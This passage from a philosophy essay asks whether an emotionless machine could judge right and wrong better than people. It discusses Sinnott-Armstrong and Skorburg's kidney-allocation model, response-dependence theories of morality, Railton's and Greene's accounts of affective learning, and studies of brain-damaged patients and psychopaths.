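4. They present pairs of patients in whom relevant features conflict, such as a younger patient who drinks heavily and an older one who doesn't. Participants choose a patient or flip a coin.
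5. A machine-learning program builds a model of each participant from some of these choices and tests it on others.

The conflicts are necessary because people are better at saying which features matter than at saying how much each one matters. In early surveys, almost all participants agreed that urgency, time on the waiting list and the chance of success should count. The vast majority wanted to exclude race, gender, religion and wealth. Participants disagreed more about criminal records and the number of a patient's dependents.

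So far, the model predicts people's actual choices, including their mistakes. To correct for ignorance, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg borrow an idea from Thurgood Marshall, a US Supreme Court justice who argued in the 1970s that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. Researchers would give participants different amounts of information and measure how their choices change. Suppose a participant passes over a woman because she joined the waiting list late, then learns that she was diagnosed late because she had worse doctors. If he changes his choice and considers the new fact relevant, he should agree that the second choice fits his values better. The model could then predict what he would choose in similar cases if he had that kind of information.

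Researchers would look for confusion by varying how much participants have to consider at once, for instance by describing each patient with three, six or nine features. Someone who gives a feature great weight only when there are nine may be confused, but she may also have a good reason to weigh it differently in combination with the others. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that it can be hard to tell which.

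Hiding features such as race from participants and the software isn't enough to remove bias, because other information, such as a postcode, can be correlated with race. Researchers would also compare the chances of black and white patients who are otherwise alike and correct the model for any gap. They would need data on race to do this, even though race must not influence the result. As of 2021, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg had not tested all of these corrections, and they expected the results to be imperfect. They also hoped to correct for inconsistency, since people can judge the same act differently on different days.

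Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg treat the observer's reactions as fallible evidence of right and wrong. Unlike Firth, they don't need those reactions to make anything right or wrong. The software therefore only has to predict how an informed, rational and impartial person would judge, which it could in principle do without emotions. But Brandt's problem also arises in practice, because two surgeons may still choose different patients after all the corrections. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest combining individual models into a group model, but they say it isn't clear which of several competing ways to combine them is best.

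### Impartial or emotionless

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say that intense anger, disgust and fear can cause moral errors by making people fixate on a few facts or respond to irrelevant ones, such as a person's looks. But they want to remove only "distorting" or "excessive" emotion, and none of their proposed experiments measures emotion directly. The person whose judgments the software predicts would still have feelings, so the inheritance objection applies here too. For example, most participants in the early surveys said that alcohol and drug abuse should affect who gets a kidney. Greene might suspect that this view partly reflects anger at people who seem to have caused their own illness. The method would still include alcohol and drug abuse as a factor, because participants endorse it.

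Being impartial is different from lacking emotion. A nurse can be impartial while feeling strong and equal compassion for everyone on the waiting list. A system that feels nothing can still favour some people over others. Giubilini and Savulescu would let their advisor favour its user's interests if she instructed it to, and a kidney model that relied on postcodes could disadvantage black patients.

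Most of the problems these designs are meant to fix can be fixed without an emotionless judge. An adviser with better information can tell a person which bin to use, whether or not the adviser feels anything. If the surgeon had to choose between anonymous descriptions of patients, his fondness for one of them would do less harm, even though he still felt it.

Giubilini and Savulescu go further and require an advisor entirely unaffected by emotion. They argue that we need a dispassionate point of view even to decide whether anger is the right response to an injustice. But a calm person who is still capable of anger can often make that decision. Their better argument is that we cannot know when our intuitions and emotions are trustworthy. If they are right, a judge might do better to ignore them all.

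Researchers could adapt the kidney method to test whether people are really so helpless. They could ask the same people to judge the same patients when angry and when calm, and correct the model only where participants agree that anger misled them.

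## The sentimentalist reply that human responses set the standard

Greene and Singer believe that feelings mislead people about right and wrong, and the designers of moral advisers hope to correct the resulting mistakes. A sentimentalist can ask what the feelings could be mistaken about. If a critic insisted that a joke was very funny, although nobody would laugh at it even with full attention and a perfect understanding of it, she would seem to have misunderstood the word "funny". If wrongness depends on human responses in the same way, a judge whose verdicts depart from those responses is mistaken and hasn't discovered something that people missed.

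The early sentimentalists preferred a comparison with colour. John Locke had separated qualities such as shape, which we can conceive of without mentioning anyone's responses, from qualities such as colour, which he took to be powers of objects to produce sensations in us. Francis Hutcheson and Hume compared moral qualities to the second kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Response-Dependence* gives a modern schema for such views. With a group in place of a single subject, it reads:

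x is wrong if and only if group G would respond with R to x in conditions C

G might be all adults, R might be disapproval, and C might be that they are calm and know the facts. Theories differ in how they define G, R and C.

### Why nothing could beat the standard

Under the schema, no judge can be more accurate than G in C. The correct verdict on x depends only on whether G would respond with R to x in C, so G's verdicts in C are always correct. A tracker could match G in C by always giving the same verdicts, but it would be wrong wherever the two disagreed.

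An "if and only if" statement isn't enough to show that human responses set the standard. A shape is circular if and only if perfect circularity-trackers, in perfect conditions for tracking circularity, would believe that it is. Nobody can judge circles better than those observers either, but only because we described them as never making a mistake about circles. Whether the shape is circular doesn't depend on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a response-dependence theory therefore has to describe C without a phrase like "whatever it takes to get it right".

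A response-dependence theory must also say that an act is wrong because people in C would disapprove of it, which leaves no separate fact for them to miss. Koons (2003), in *Why Response-Dependence Theories of Morality Are False*, points out that the schema could instead be true because people in C are good at noticing which acts are already wrong. They would then be perfectly accurate, but we would need evidence of that, as we would for any other detector.

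Sentimentalists have several reasons for thinking that human responses set the moral standard. The philosopher Jesse Prinz asks what lying, stealing, polluting and insulting people have in common apart from our frowning on them. Someone who thinks wrongness is a natural property independent of our responses may have to define it with a very long and untidy list. Response-dependence also explains how people with different moral theories can disagree. If "wrong" meant "fails to maximise happiness", a Kantian who condemned a lie that made everyone happier would be misusing the word, but she and the utilitarian both seem to understand it. The view also explains why people trust their feelings on moral questions. *Moral Sentimentalism in Counterfactual Contexts* says that, on such a view, moral sentiment makes things the way it depicts them. Someone who thinks moral truths are independent of feeling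 has to explain why our feelings would correspond to them.

Response-dependence theorists distinguish wrongness from the features that make an act wrong, so their theory does not turn Marta's feelings into the man's reason for keeping his promise. If his act is wrong, it is wrong because he broke his word to a dying friend. The theory adds that breaking one's word counts against an act because G would respond to it in a certain way in C.

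The debunker counted the extra 3 points that people gave to pushing the stranger as bias only by assuming that the correct rating was 5. A response-dependence theorist won't grant that assumption in advance. If G would still rate the push at 8 in C, then 8 is correct, and a tracker that outputs 5 is off by 3. To call the extra points bias, the debunker has to show that they would disappear in C, perhaps once people learned that they were responding to personal force. The points may well disappear, but the debunker's case would still rest on a prediction about human responses.

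### Three gaps below the ceiling

The ceiling protects G in C and nobody else. Suppose that G in C would rate the wrongness of what the man did with the ashes at 6 out of 10. Marta is harder on promise-breakers than most people, so even in C she would put it at 7. Today she has slept badly and her actual response is an 8. A friend is listening, and Marta doesn't want to seem callous, so she says "nine". Her total error is the sum of three gaps:

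9 − 6 = (9 − 8) + (8 − 7) + (7 − 6)

The first bracket is the gap between what Marta says and how she responds, the second is the gap between her response today and her response in C, and the third is the gap between one person and the group. A tracker that outputs 6.5 is closer to the standard of 6 than Marta's words, her present feeling or the feeling she would have in C, but it can't improve on that standard.

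The gaps can go in opposite directions. If Marta had softened her answer out of politeness, she might have said "six" and been right by accident. Asking more people doesn't always help either. If everyone has heard that the road to the lake was open when a landslide had closed it, they may all wrongly condemn the man, while a tracker with the correct information could get it right. So a sentimentalist can accept that a machine might judge better than any actual human, and deny only that it could judge better than G would in C.

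Colour measurement offers an illustration. In 1931 the International Commission on Illumination, known by its French initials CIE, adopted a "standard observer". It rested on experiments by David Wright and John Guild, in which 17 people in all adjusted mixtures of three coloured lights until the mixture matched a test light. The CIE converted the averaged results into three curves, usually written x̄, ȳ and z̄, which assign three numbers to light of each wavelength λ. An instrument measures the amount of light, S(λ), that reaches it from a sample at each wavelength, and then adds up:

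X = Σ S(λ) · x̄(λ)

It calculates Y and Z in the same way from the other two curves. Two samples with the same X, Y and Z match for the standard observer, even if their mixtures of wavelengths are different.

A good instrument can apply this standard more reliably than most people. A person's eyes may differ from the average, she may be looking under a yellowish lamp, and she may say "the same" when she can see a slight difference. These correspond to Marta's three gaps. But the instrument can't show that two samples with equal values are different colours on the 1931 scale. If its readings imply that they are, it needs recalibrating.

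But the standard observer is only a table of numbers, and it can misrepresent the people it was based on. Later researchers found that the 1931 table understates people's sensitivity to light at the violet end of the spectrum. The table can't be wrong about the scale it defines, but it was somewhat wrong about human vision. A collection of human moral verdicts has the same weakness. No tracker can match the collection better than the collection itself does, but if the people who supplied the verdicts were tired or badly informed, a tracker that departs from some of them may be closer to what G would say in C.

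### The sentiments people already have

The simplest theories leave C almost empty. For Prinz, wrongness is "the property of being the object of disapprobation" (quoted in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *The Emotional Construction of Morals*). Disapprobation is a sentiment, which he defines as a lasting disposition to feel emotions such as anger, contempt or guilt. An undiscovered murder can therefore be wrong even though nobody is angry about it.

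Prinz's definition requires only that some observer have the sentiment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that almost every act has someone who disapproves of it and someone who approves, so the same act would be both wrong and right. The usual remedy is to make wrongness relative, so that an act is wrong-for-Marta if she has a sentiment against it. G then contains only Marta, so there is no gap between her and the group. The other two gaps remain, because her sleepless night may make her judge more harshly than her settled sentiment would lead her to, and she may misreport what she feels. A tracker that had learned her dispositions could therefore still be right about what is wrong-for-Marta when she was mistaken.

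If a person's sentiments settle what is wrong for her, her only possible moral mistakes are mistakes about her own sentiments, and she could correct all of them by introspection. The view also seems to imply that slavery would become right if people came to approve of it. A model that accurately predicted the sentiments of committed slaveholders would then be an excellent judge of what was right for them, though most people would say it had learned to repeat a terrible moral error.

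### Responses in ideal conditions

David Lewis (2009), in *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, holds that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. To value something, on his account, is to desire to desire it. A smoker who longs for a cigarette but wishes she didn't desires it without valuing it. Lewis's ideal conditions centre on imagining the thing as fully and vividly as possible. He suggests that a person who wants to know whether something is valuable should try to get into these conditions, check that she has really managed it, and notice whether she then values the thing.

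This allows for many moral mistakes, since few people have vividly imagined what slavery is like for a slave. A person who can't get into ideal conditions can only guess how she would respond in them, so a tracker that guessed better would be the better judge. But someone would have to check its guesses, and the only direct test is to put people into those conditions and ask them.

Michael Smith (1989) describes the conditions in terms of reasoning. On the theory he favours, an act is right for an agent if and only if the agent would desire to do it after deliberating by valid principles of reason. One candidate is a principle of limited altruism, which says that if someone is in pain and you can relieve it, doing so is desirable, other things being equal. Smith compares this to the principle that if an end is desirable, so are the means to it. On the altruism principle, a person who accepts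 that someone is in pain and that she can help, but sees nothing desirable in helping, has made a mistake in reasoning. Smith admits that there may be no valid principles of this kind. If there are none, either every judgment that an act is right is strictly false or we should revise our idea of rightness.

In Smith's version, nobody can improve on a person who deliberates perfectly, but this limit isn't specific to humans. He says that all rational creatures would have the desire in question if they reasoned by such principles. Human feeling doesn't make the principles valid, so a machine without emotions that reasoned by them could reach the same conclusions about what people should do, and more often than people do. A sentimentalist who wants human responses to set the standard needs a theory closer to Lewis's than to Smith's.

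David Enoch has raised a problem for any theory that relies on ideal conditions. We have good reason to prefer thermometer readings taken in the shade, because the air's temperature doesn't depend on the reading and thermometers measure it more accurately out of direct sunlight. But if there is no moral fact apart from our responses, it is unclear why the calm, informed response should count for more than the angry, ignorant one. A theorist who answers that calm people see more clearly what is wrong has admitted that some things are wrong independently of our responses, so human responses no longer limit how good a moral judge can be.

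The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a reply from Hume, who thought people correct their first reactions for a practical reason. If each of us judged from our own position, favouring friends and resenting rivals, we would constantly contradict one another and could hardly talk about anyone's character. We therefore look for a point of view that everyone can share. This explains, without assuming an independent moral fact, why impartiality belongs in C. It does less to explain why full information and vivid imagination belong there, since people who are ignorant of the same things can still agree.

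### Responses that an act merits

Other sentimentalists hold that an act is wrong if and only if it *merits* a certain response. John McDowell defended a view of this kind in *Values and Secondary Qualities* (1985), in reply to J. L. Mackie's argument that objective values would be too unlike anything else in the universe to be credible. McDowell compared moral properties to colours. As Singh (2022) explains in *Considering Dispositional Moral Realism*, we can't fully say what redness is without mentioning how red things look to us, yet red things are really there, and people can be wrong about which things are red. David Wiggins holds a similar view. Neither philosopher tries to define wrongness in value-free terms, and McDowell describes moral properties and our responses to them as siblings, with neither coming first.

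Changing "would cause" to "merits" weakens the ceiling argument considerably. Koons observes that slavery always merited outrage, even if most people were once incapable of feeling it. Under the new schema, even calm and well-informed people can fail to give an act the response it merits, so a tracker that was better at recognising what merits outrage could in principle be more accurate than all of them.

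A defender of the ceiling could say that nobody beats a fully virtuous person, who always responds as an act merits. That is true, but she is much like the perfect tracker of circles. We have described her as someone who gets it right, and it doesn't follow that any actual or possible human being does.

López de Sa (2006), in *Values vs. secondary qualities*, finds a related tension in McDowell's argument, which on one reading secures the reality of values but doesn't answer Mackie, and on another answers Mackie but leaves the reality of values in doubt. Someone who wants to use McDowell against the possibility of a superhuman judge faces a similar choice. If merit goes beyond what people would feel, everyone can fall short of it, and if it doesn't, the view reverts to a theory like Lewis's.

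Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson hold that an emotion presents its object as having certain features, and that the emotion is fitting if the object has them. Envy presents a rival as possessing something desirable that you lack. If a colleague wins the promotion you wanted, envy may be fitting even though it would be petty to feel it. If a demon threatens to hurt you unless you admire it, you have an excellent reason to admire it, but the demon still isn't admirable. So a tracker of fitting responses has to work out whether things are as the emotion presents them, rather than predict what people would feel under every kind of pressure or what it would be useful or nice for them to feel.

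Some of that work, such as finding out who was promoted, needs no feeling. Whether the promotion was desirable is an evaluative question, and a sentimentalist will probably say that the answer again depends on human responses. Adam Smith's theory makes this dependence explicit. He thought the only precise measure of whether a feeling is fitting is the sympathetic feelings of an impartial and well-informed spectator. Relying on those feelings brings back the ceiling, along with Enoch's question about why this spectator's feelings should count for more than anyone else's.

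### Whether emotions line up with wrongness

Koons's main objection concerns R. He describes a surviving Tibetan monk whose fellow monks had been killed by Chinese soldiers. The monk was deeply saddened by the stain on the soldiers' souls. Someone else might have felt rage, disgust or bitterness at the killings, and Koons thinks none of these feelings would be a mistake. So if R is anger, the theory wrongly implies that the monk responded incorrectly. Anger can also be a proper response to incompetence, which isn't immoral. Koons concludes that no single emotion corresponds to wrongness. He also rejects a list such as "anger or disgust or sadness", because a permissible act could satisfy it by making people angry.

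The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that blame can take the form of different responses in different contexts. It cites Prinz's view that we feel disgust when others violate what we take to be the natural order and shame when we violate it ourselves. This answers the first half of the objection, because the monk's sadness and another person's rage could both be forms of blame. It doesn't yet explain how anger at a murderer differs from anger at a clumsy waiter.

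Prinz's account of sentiments suggests a way to do that. A moral sentiment is a disposition to blame oneself as well as others. Marta would feel guilty if she broke a promise to a dying friend. If she spilled the soup, she might be embarrassed but probably wouldn't feel guilty, so her anger at the waiter doesn't come from a moral sentiment. The test is rough, since some people do feel guilty about spilled soup, but it makes Koons's conclusion seem hasty. It also means a tracker built to predict only anger would be predicting the wrong thing.

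Sentimentalists could also let R be a judgment, such as the belief that the act is wrong. Koons aims his objection only at theories built on feelings and desires, and finds this alternative less worrying. But it makes the theory much less sentimentalist. Lewis complained that if valuing were just believing, nothing in the concept would explain why valuing is a favourable attitude.

Koons has another argument, which applies whatever feeling or desire R stands for. Theorists like Lewis assume that people in C would largely agree. But a person's dispositions already reflect her moral upbringing and commitments. A supporter of animal rights would probably go on condemning the painless killing of animals for food, however vividly she imagined it, and someone else might never condemn it. The theorist can't require people in C to start with the correct commitments without assuming the answer. If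 they start with none, Koons expects their responses to be too crude to settle much. Differences in prior commitments would explain the disagreement Brandt predicted between ideal observers. Where G would split, the schema gives no single verdict for a tracker to match, and neither side is the ceiling for the other.

### If our sentiments changed

If human taste changed so that brownies no longer tasted sweet to anyone, it seems natural to say that they would no longer be sweet. Likewise, if nobody were disposed to fear lions, lions wouldn't be frightening. *Moral Sentimentalism in Counterfactual Contexts* contrasts these claims with the claim that torturing people for pleasure might not be wrong if our moral sentiments were very different. Most people reject even this weak version, which uses "might" instead of "would". Children make a similar distinction early. Neil Levy reports that children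 who think it wrong for a boy to wear a dress to school usually change their minds if the teacher allows it, but are likely to keep saying that hitting another child is wrong, whatever the teacher permits.

Simon Blackburn uses the same contrast against the comparison with colour. He says that if our eyes changed so that everything red looked blue, there would no longer be any red things, but if we all came to think it permissible to kill innocent children, it would not become permissible, and we would have become worse people. Singh replies that a change in everyone's moral beliefs is like bad lighting. A red object that looks purple in a dim room is still red, and people with altered moral beliefs can still be wrong. This reply works if the change takes people out of C, for example because they have become partial or stopped noticing suffering. Blackburn can avoid the reply by supposing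 that the people who approve of the killing are calm, impartial and fully informed.

A more common reply, which Wiggins adopts and Lewis considers, ties the standard to the responses people actually have. An act counts as wrong in any imagined situation if we, with our present dispositions, would respond to it with R in C. The imagined people who enjoy torture therefore do wrong by our standard, which is the only one there is. Lewis doubted that this was enough, because he thought it made the worry harder to express without removing it. The imagined people could tie "wrong" to their own responses in the same way, and the theory gives us no reason to prefer our word to theirs except that it is ours.

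*Moral Sentimentalism in Counterfactual Contexts* offers a different solution, based on the philosopher Stephen Yablo's idea of a *response-enabled* property. Whether an outline is oval depends only on its geometry, so it would stay oval if human eyesight changed. But the outlines we call oval may have no simple formula in common, and we group them because of how they look to us. Wrongness could work similarly. The facts that make torture wrong would then not include our emotions, even though our emotions lead us to group torture with theft and betrayal. This explains why torture would stay wrong if our emotions changed, and it still gives sentiment a role in moral thought.

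Both replies change which human responses the ceiling protects. If actual human responses fix what "wrong" applies to, nothing can overrule those responses in C, but people whose sentiments later drifted could be corrected. Suppose developers built a tracker that matched our responses in C perfectly, and two centuries later people had come to enjoy cruelty. The tracker would still classify cruelty as wrong, and on either reply it would be right and those people would be mistaken.

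## Emotions as carriers of moral information

Feelings could be evidence for a moral judge even if they don't determine what is right. A person who smells gas in a kitchen has evidence of a leak, though the leak doesn't depend on anyone's sense of smell. Marta's pang may likewise be evidence of something about the broken promise.

### Feelings that learn from experience

The philosopher Peter Railton has tried to explain how feelings could come to carry moral information. In *The affective dog and its rational tale* (2014), he describes affect as a flexible learning system that builds and keeps correcting an "evaluative landscape", a kind of map of how good or bad things are likely to be.

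One of his examples, which Greene (2017) retells in *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, is a fictional defence lawyer in a murder trial. She has presented strong evidence in her usual detached and meticulous style, but she senses that she isn't reaching the jurors. As the feeling grows, she drops that style, looks each juror in the eye and speaks from the heart. She wins the case. The jurors had found her cold and condescending, and she had sensed this before she could have explained it.

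The simplest textbook rule for learning from experience shows how a feeling could contain information that the person can't put into words:

new expectation = old expectation + a × (outcome − old expectation)

Here a is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that determines how far one surprise changes the expectation. Suppose a is 0.4 and the lawyer initially expects her detached style to score 8 out of 10 with the jury. On the first day she reads the jurors' faces as a 3, so her expectation falls to 8 + 0.4 × (3 − 8) = 6. After another 3 on the second day, it falls to 4.8. If she expects a heartfelt speech to score 5, she will now feel drawn to it. She doesn't have to know these numbers. She notices only that carrying on as before feels wrong, a feeling that sums up two days of watching the jury.

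Railton thinks the real system is much more sophisticated than this. In *Moral Learning* (2017), he describes experiments on rats that have explored a maze and formed a mental map of it. When a rat comes to an important junction, activity in the map runs ahead down each path in turn. If the rat picks one and doesn't hear the click of the food tray, the activity can spread down the other path, and the rat turns back. While the rat rests, the activity also traces routes it has never taken, including short cuts. A learner like this can be ready for situations it hasn't met.

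This explains only how an animal learns what is good for itself. To explain how people learn morality, Railton relies on empathy, as Hume did. People simulate being in someone else's position, so they can learn from others' experiences as well as their own. Railton cites research suggesting that even infants form expectations about how good or bad people and actions are, and that these don't simply reflect the infant's own point of view. Empathy may therefore correct a mistaken moral response, as a burn corrects a child who reaches for the stove. If someone thinks a joke is harmless and then feels its target's humiliation, her expectation was wrong and she can revise it. Railton adds that people who learn in this way can come to disagree with their community's norms.

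On this account, Marta's pang might draw on every let-down she has witnessed or suffered, and it might be a better guide than any reason she could give. In a story by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, an adult brother and sister, Mark and Julie, decide to have sex once. They use several forms of birth control, and the experience does them no harm. Most people condemn them but struggle to say why, which Haidt calls "moral dumbfounding". Railton replies that the siblings were playing Russian roulette with their relationship. If so, people who condemn them are reacting to a real risk, and the harmless outcome doesn't show that they are wrong, just as surviving Russian roulette doesn't show that the game was safe.

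### Feeling as a way of perceiving value

Railton compares affect to a learner, while other philosophers compare it to sight. In *The Authority of Affect*, Johnston (2001) argues that we can't see the specific ways in which a person or situation is appealing or repellent unless it affects us appropriately. Without that response we are "aspect-blind", and the world looks more neutral than it is. Someone who has never seen cherry red can know that it is a shade of red but can't judge much about it. Likewise, Johnston thinks, someone who has never been moved by anything could apply a general word such as "horrific" but would miss the particular way in which a given scene is horrific.

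A debunker may say that our feelings make a neutral world seem to contain values. Perhaps our ancestors came to feel disgust at rotting carcasses because those who felt it caught fewer infections, whether or not carcasses were really disgusting. Johnston answers that the evidence equally supports the view that our ancestors survived because they could detect what was disgusting independently of their feelings. At best, this reply shows that the evidence favours neither side. The risk of infection seems enough to explain why disgust was useful, so Johnston has to argue on other grounds that we may believe in values even when we don't need them to explain our feelings.

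His examples are also quite unlike broken promises. He is mainly concerned with values such as beauty, charm and banality, and he sets aside emotions such as anger, which he thinks usually arise after something has already attracted or repelled us. He believes our ethical life begins with this attraction or repulsion, but he allows that a cool appraisal is sometimes appropriate, so even on his view a good judge needn't respond with feeling every time.

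*Taking the Perceptual Analogy Seriously*, by Michael Milona, defends the view that all our substantive knowledge of value, including knowledge of right and wrong, rests on emotion, much as our knowledge of the physical world rests on perception. When a woman is indignant at a carer's harsh punishment of a toddler, the punishment seems unjust to her. This gives her a reason to believe it is unjust, just as seeing a cat on the mat gives her a reason to believe the cat is there.

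András Szigeti objects that emotions can persist when we know they are mistaken. A man strapped into a safety harness may be afraid of falling even though he knows he won't. If he can overrule his fear, Szigeti argues, emotion can't be the final authority on questions of value. Milona points out that visual illusions can persist in the same way. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length still look unequal after we have measured them. We overrule that appearance by relying on other perceptions, such as what we saw when we measured the lines. Similarly, a person who dismisses one emotional reaction may be relying on beliefs about value that she formed through other emotional reactions.

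Hutton (2025) offers another defence of emotions in *Unreliable emotions and ethical knowledge*, while accepting that many are unreliable. Hutton argues that a moderately virtuous person can still form reliable beliefs from them if she learns to notice when they are likely to be wrong. The warning signs include her mood, other people's reactions and a sense of unease about the emotion. Marta, for example, might remember her sleepless night and wait until the next day to judge the man. An affect-free judge couldn't check its own verdicts with several of these signs, because they are feelings, but it also wouldn't have the moods that make emotions unreliable.

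The comparison with sight doesn't show that a judge without emotions would be inaccurate. A man who has been blind from birth can know that ripe tomatoes are red because sighted people have told him, so his knowledge depends on their eyesight. Such a judge could depend on people's emotions in the same way.

### Why a good learner can still be wrong

Greene accepts much of Railton's account. He once suggested that people recoil from pushing the stranger off the footbridge because of an inborn reaction to that kind of violence, but by 2017 he thought learning played the dominant role. He and Railton differ over how much to trust the results of affective learning, though Greene says they have no fundamental disagreement about its strengths and weaknesses.

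According to Greene, a learner needs good data, meaning cases similar enough to those it will face later. Someone who has learned to fish in the Caribbean may do well in the Mediterranean but not when ice fishing in Manitoba. The learner also needs good training, meaning feedback that rewards what matters. Greene imagines a rat whose favourite food contains a slow poison it can't detect. Because every meal rewards the rat for eating the food, it will die sooner if it learns well.

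Greene adds that a feeling can be flexible while we are acquiring it and inflexible when we use it. In a well-known type of experiment, researchers train a rat to press a lever for food, let it eat until it wants no more, and put it back in the box. Under some conditions it presses the lever again, because the training has attached a good feeling to the lever itself. An animal that used a model of its actions' consequences would not. Following the psychologists Molly Crockett and Fiery Cushman, Greene thinks many moral intuitions are like the rat's urge to press. Someone who learned from ordinary life that shoving people is terrible will feel the same horror in the footbridge case, where a shove would save five lives. She can overrule the horror but can't make it go away. Greene admits that some intuitions may draw on an unconscious model of consequences, but he expects these to be rather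 inflexible too, since people can't inspect such a model and correct it.

Greene thinks moral intuitions work fairly well for "Me versus Us" problems, in which a person's interests conflict with those of her group. Children learn early not to hit, steal or break promises, and they get plenty of practice. Intuitions do much worse on "Us versus Them" problems, in which groups with different values or interests disagree. A person who grows up in one group gets approval for sharing its views on abortion or the death penalty, so her feelings may reflect only what her group rewards.

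To illustrate this, Greene changes Railton's story. In his version, the lawyer's client belongs to a disadvantaged minority, and the prosecutor is even better than she is at sensing what will move the jury. He plays on the jurors' prejudices so subtly that they convict an innocent man. The prosecutor's feelings carry excellent information about the jurors but none about whether the verdict would be just. Railton's original lawyer wins because she reads the jury well, and she also seems to be on the right side only because the story is written that way.

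Greene also says that when moral intuitions conflict, they must be wrong at least half the time. This is true of any two people who contradict each other, provided the same standard applies to both, but not of a whole population. If nine people in ten are on the right side of a dispute, only a tenth of the intuitions are wrong. Greene's argument about training is more convincing, because it gives a reason to expect mistakes on both sides.

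*Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* makes a more general objection. It grants that sophisticated and rational learning systems produce our intuitions, but argues that philosophers who rely on an intuition must still give some reason to trust it. The poisoned rat shows why, since there was nothing wrong with how it learned. The objection requires anyone who relies on moral feelings to show that the data and the training were good, though it doesn't show that those feelings are usually wrong.

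Milona might answer that any check on our emotions has to rely on other emotions, just as any check on what we see has to rely on sight. But people with normal eyesight agree about nearly everything in front of them, and a ruler gives the same result whoever uses it. People agree much less in their moral feelings, particularly on the "Us versus Them" problems. So the comparison with sight is most convincing for familiar cases like the broken promise.

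### What happens when people feel less

If feelings carry moral information, people who have lost some of their feelings should judge differently, and perhaps worse. *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) tested six patients who, as adults, had suffered damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that is necessary for normal emotion. Disturbing pictures no longer produced a normal skin response in these patients, and five of them had severely reduced empathy, embarrassment and guilt. Their general intelligence was mostly intact. The researchers compared them with 12 healthy people and 12 patients with damage to other parts of the brain.

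Everyone read 50 scenarios (18 non-moral, 11 impersonal moral dilemmas and 21 personal ones) and answered questions of the form "Would you do this in order to achieve that?" The groups' answers didn't differ significantly on the non-moral or impersonal scenarios. The groups also agreed on eight of the personal ones. For example, all six patients said they would not abandon a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it.

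The other 13 personal dilemmas set a serious harm against a greater benefit, as in the case of the crying baby and the soldiers. In every one, a larger proportion of the six patients said yes than of either comparison group. The patients' odds of saying yes were 4.7 times those of the healthy people. For example, if 40% of healthy people said yes to a dilemma, about 76% of the patients would. Because there were only six patients, the true ratio could be much smaller or larger.

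Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on rules they still knew, such as not harming people and saving as many as possible. Those rules give a clear answer about the abandoned baby but conflict over the smothered one, where the patients lacked the emotion that normally holds people back. The study therefore supports the claim that emotion influences verdicts on hard cases, but it can't show whether the missing emotion would have informed the patients' judgment or distorted it. Greene could say that the damage freed them from a misleading emotional response, while a deontologist could say that they no longer noticed something important about killing a child.

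The patients are also a poor model of a judge without emotions, since people with this kind of damage can still be short-tempered when provoked. In a bargaining game, such patients rejected unfair offers of money unusually often, which researchers attributed to poorly controlled anger. A brain-imaging study that Greene co-authored linked the amygdala to the immediate bad feeling about pushing someone, and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex to the later step of weighing that feeling against the lives that could be saved. Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex could therefore disrupt the weighing and leave some of the initial feeling in place. These patients had also felt normal emotions for decades before the damage, so their preserved knowledge of right and wrong may come in large part from feelings they once had.

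The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio describes a patient, Elliot, whose case suggests that losing emotion can do more general harm. As Nerantzi (2025) recounts in *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?*, Elliot was a businessman until a tumour and the surgery to treat it damaged his frontal lobe. Afterwards he was emotionally numb, took irrational risks and could be paralysed by a choice as trivial as which doctor's appointment to take. Damasio came to think that without emotion Elliot couldn't give different options different values. That is a serious problem for a person running his own life, but a tracker wouldn't necessarily have it, because it can learn from its training how much to value each option.

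Psychopathic offenders are the other group that researchers often study, because a lack of guilt and empathy is among the signs of psychopathy. Earlier work by the psychologist James Blair found that they don't properly distinguish moral from conventional wrongs. Most people think hitting a waiter is a different kind of wrong from wearing pyjamas to his restaurant, but the psychopaths tended to treat the two as equally forbidden.

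Later results were less clear. In *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) tested 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders from the same Dutch forensic hospital and 35 healthy men. Unlike the other two groups, the psychopaths showed no significant rise in the stress hormone cortisol during a stressful task. All the men answered 21 of the dilemmas that Koenigs and colleagues had used. Every group said yes more often to impersonal harms than to personal ones, and the groups' answers did not differ significantly.

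Cima and colleagues conclude that their results refute the strong claim that we need emotional processes to judge moral dilemmas. But 14 psychopaths are too few to rule out a moderate difference. The psychopaths' average was higher than the other groups' on eight of the 11 personal dilemmas in which the harm would benefit other people, and on four of these the gap was between 20 and 40 percentage points. The study fits both the view that psychopaths judge such cases normally and a weaker version of what Koenigs and colleagues found in their patients.

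Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl tested Blair's distinction again with a larger sample in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012). An offender who wants to seem reformed may say that everything is seriously wrong, even breaches of convention. To prevent this, they told 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy that exactly half of the acts were moral wrongs and asked them to sort the acts into two groups. Overall psychopathy scores didn't predict how well the prisoners did. However, *Psychopaths and blame* reports that prisoners who scored higher on the emotional traits of psychopathy did worse, and that intelligence accounted for 54% of the variation in performance. That paper suggests that clever prisoners could work out the answers from how other people use moral words, while those who couldn't had to rely on their own impaired reactions.

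The wording of the question may explain some of the conflict between studies. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* reports an experiment in which 102 students answered two questions about each dilemma. Those with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would do the harmful act for the greater good, but no more likely to say it was acceptable. Koenigs and Cima both asked people what they would do, so the brain-damaged patients may have differed from others partly in what they were willing to do, and not only in what they thought was right.

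Trolley-style dilemmas may also be the wrong test. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that people can answer them by abstract reasoning, and that a lack of feeling should matter more for judgments about causing distress. In its community samples, psychopathic traits affected judgments about frightening or upsetting people. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study that asked American online workers either what they themselves found acceptable or what society would accept. The results suggested that psychopathic people differ in their own standards and in their understanding of other people's.

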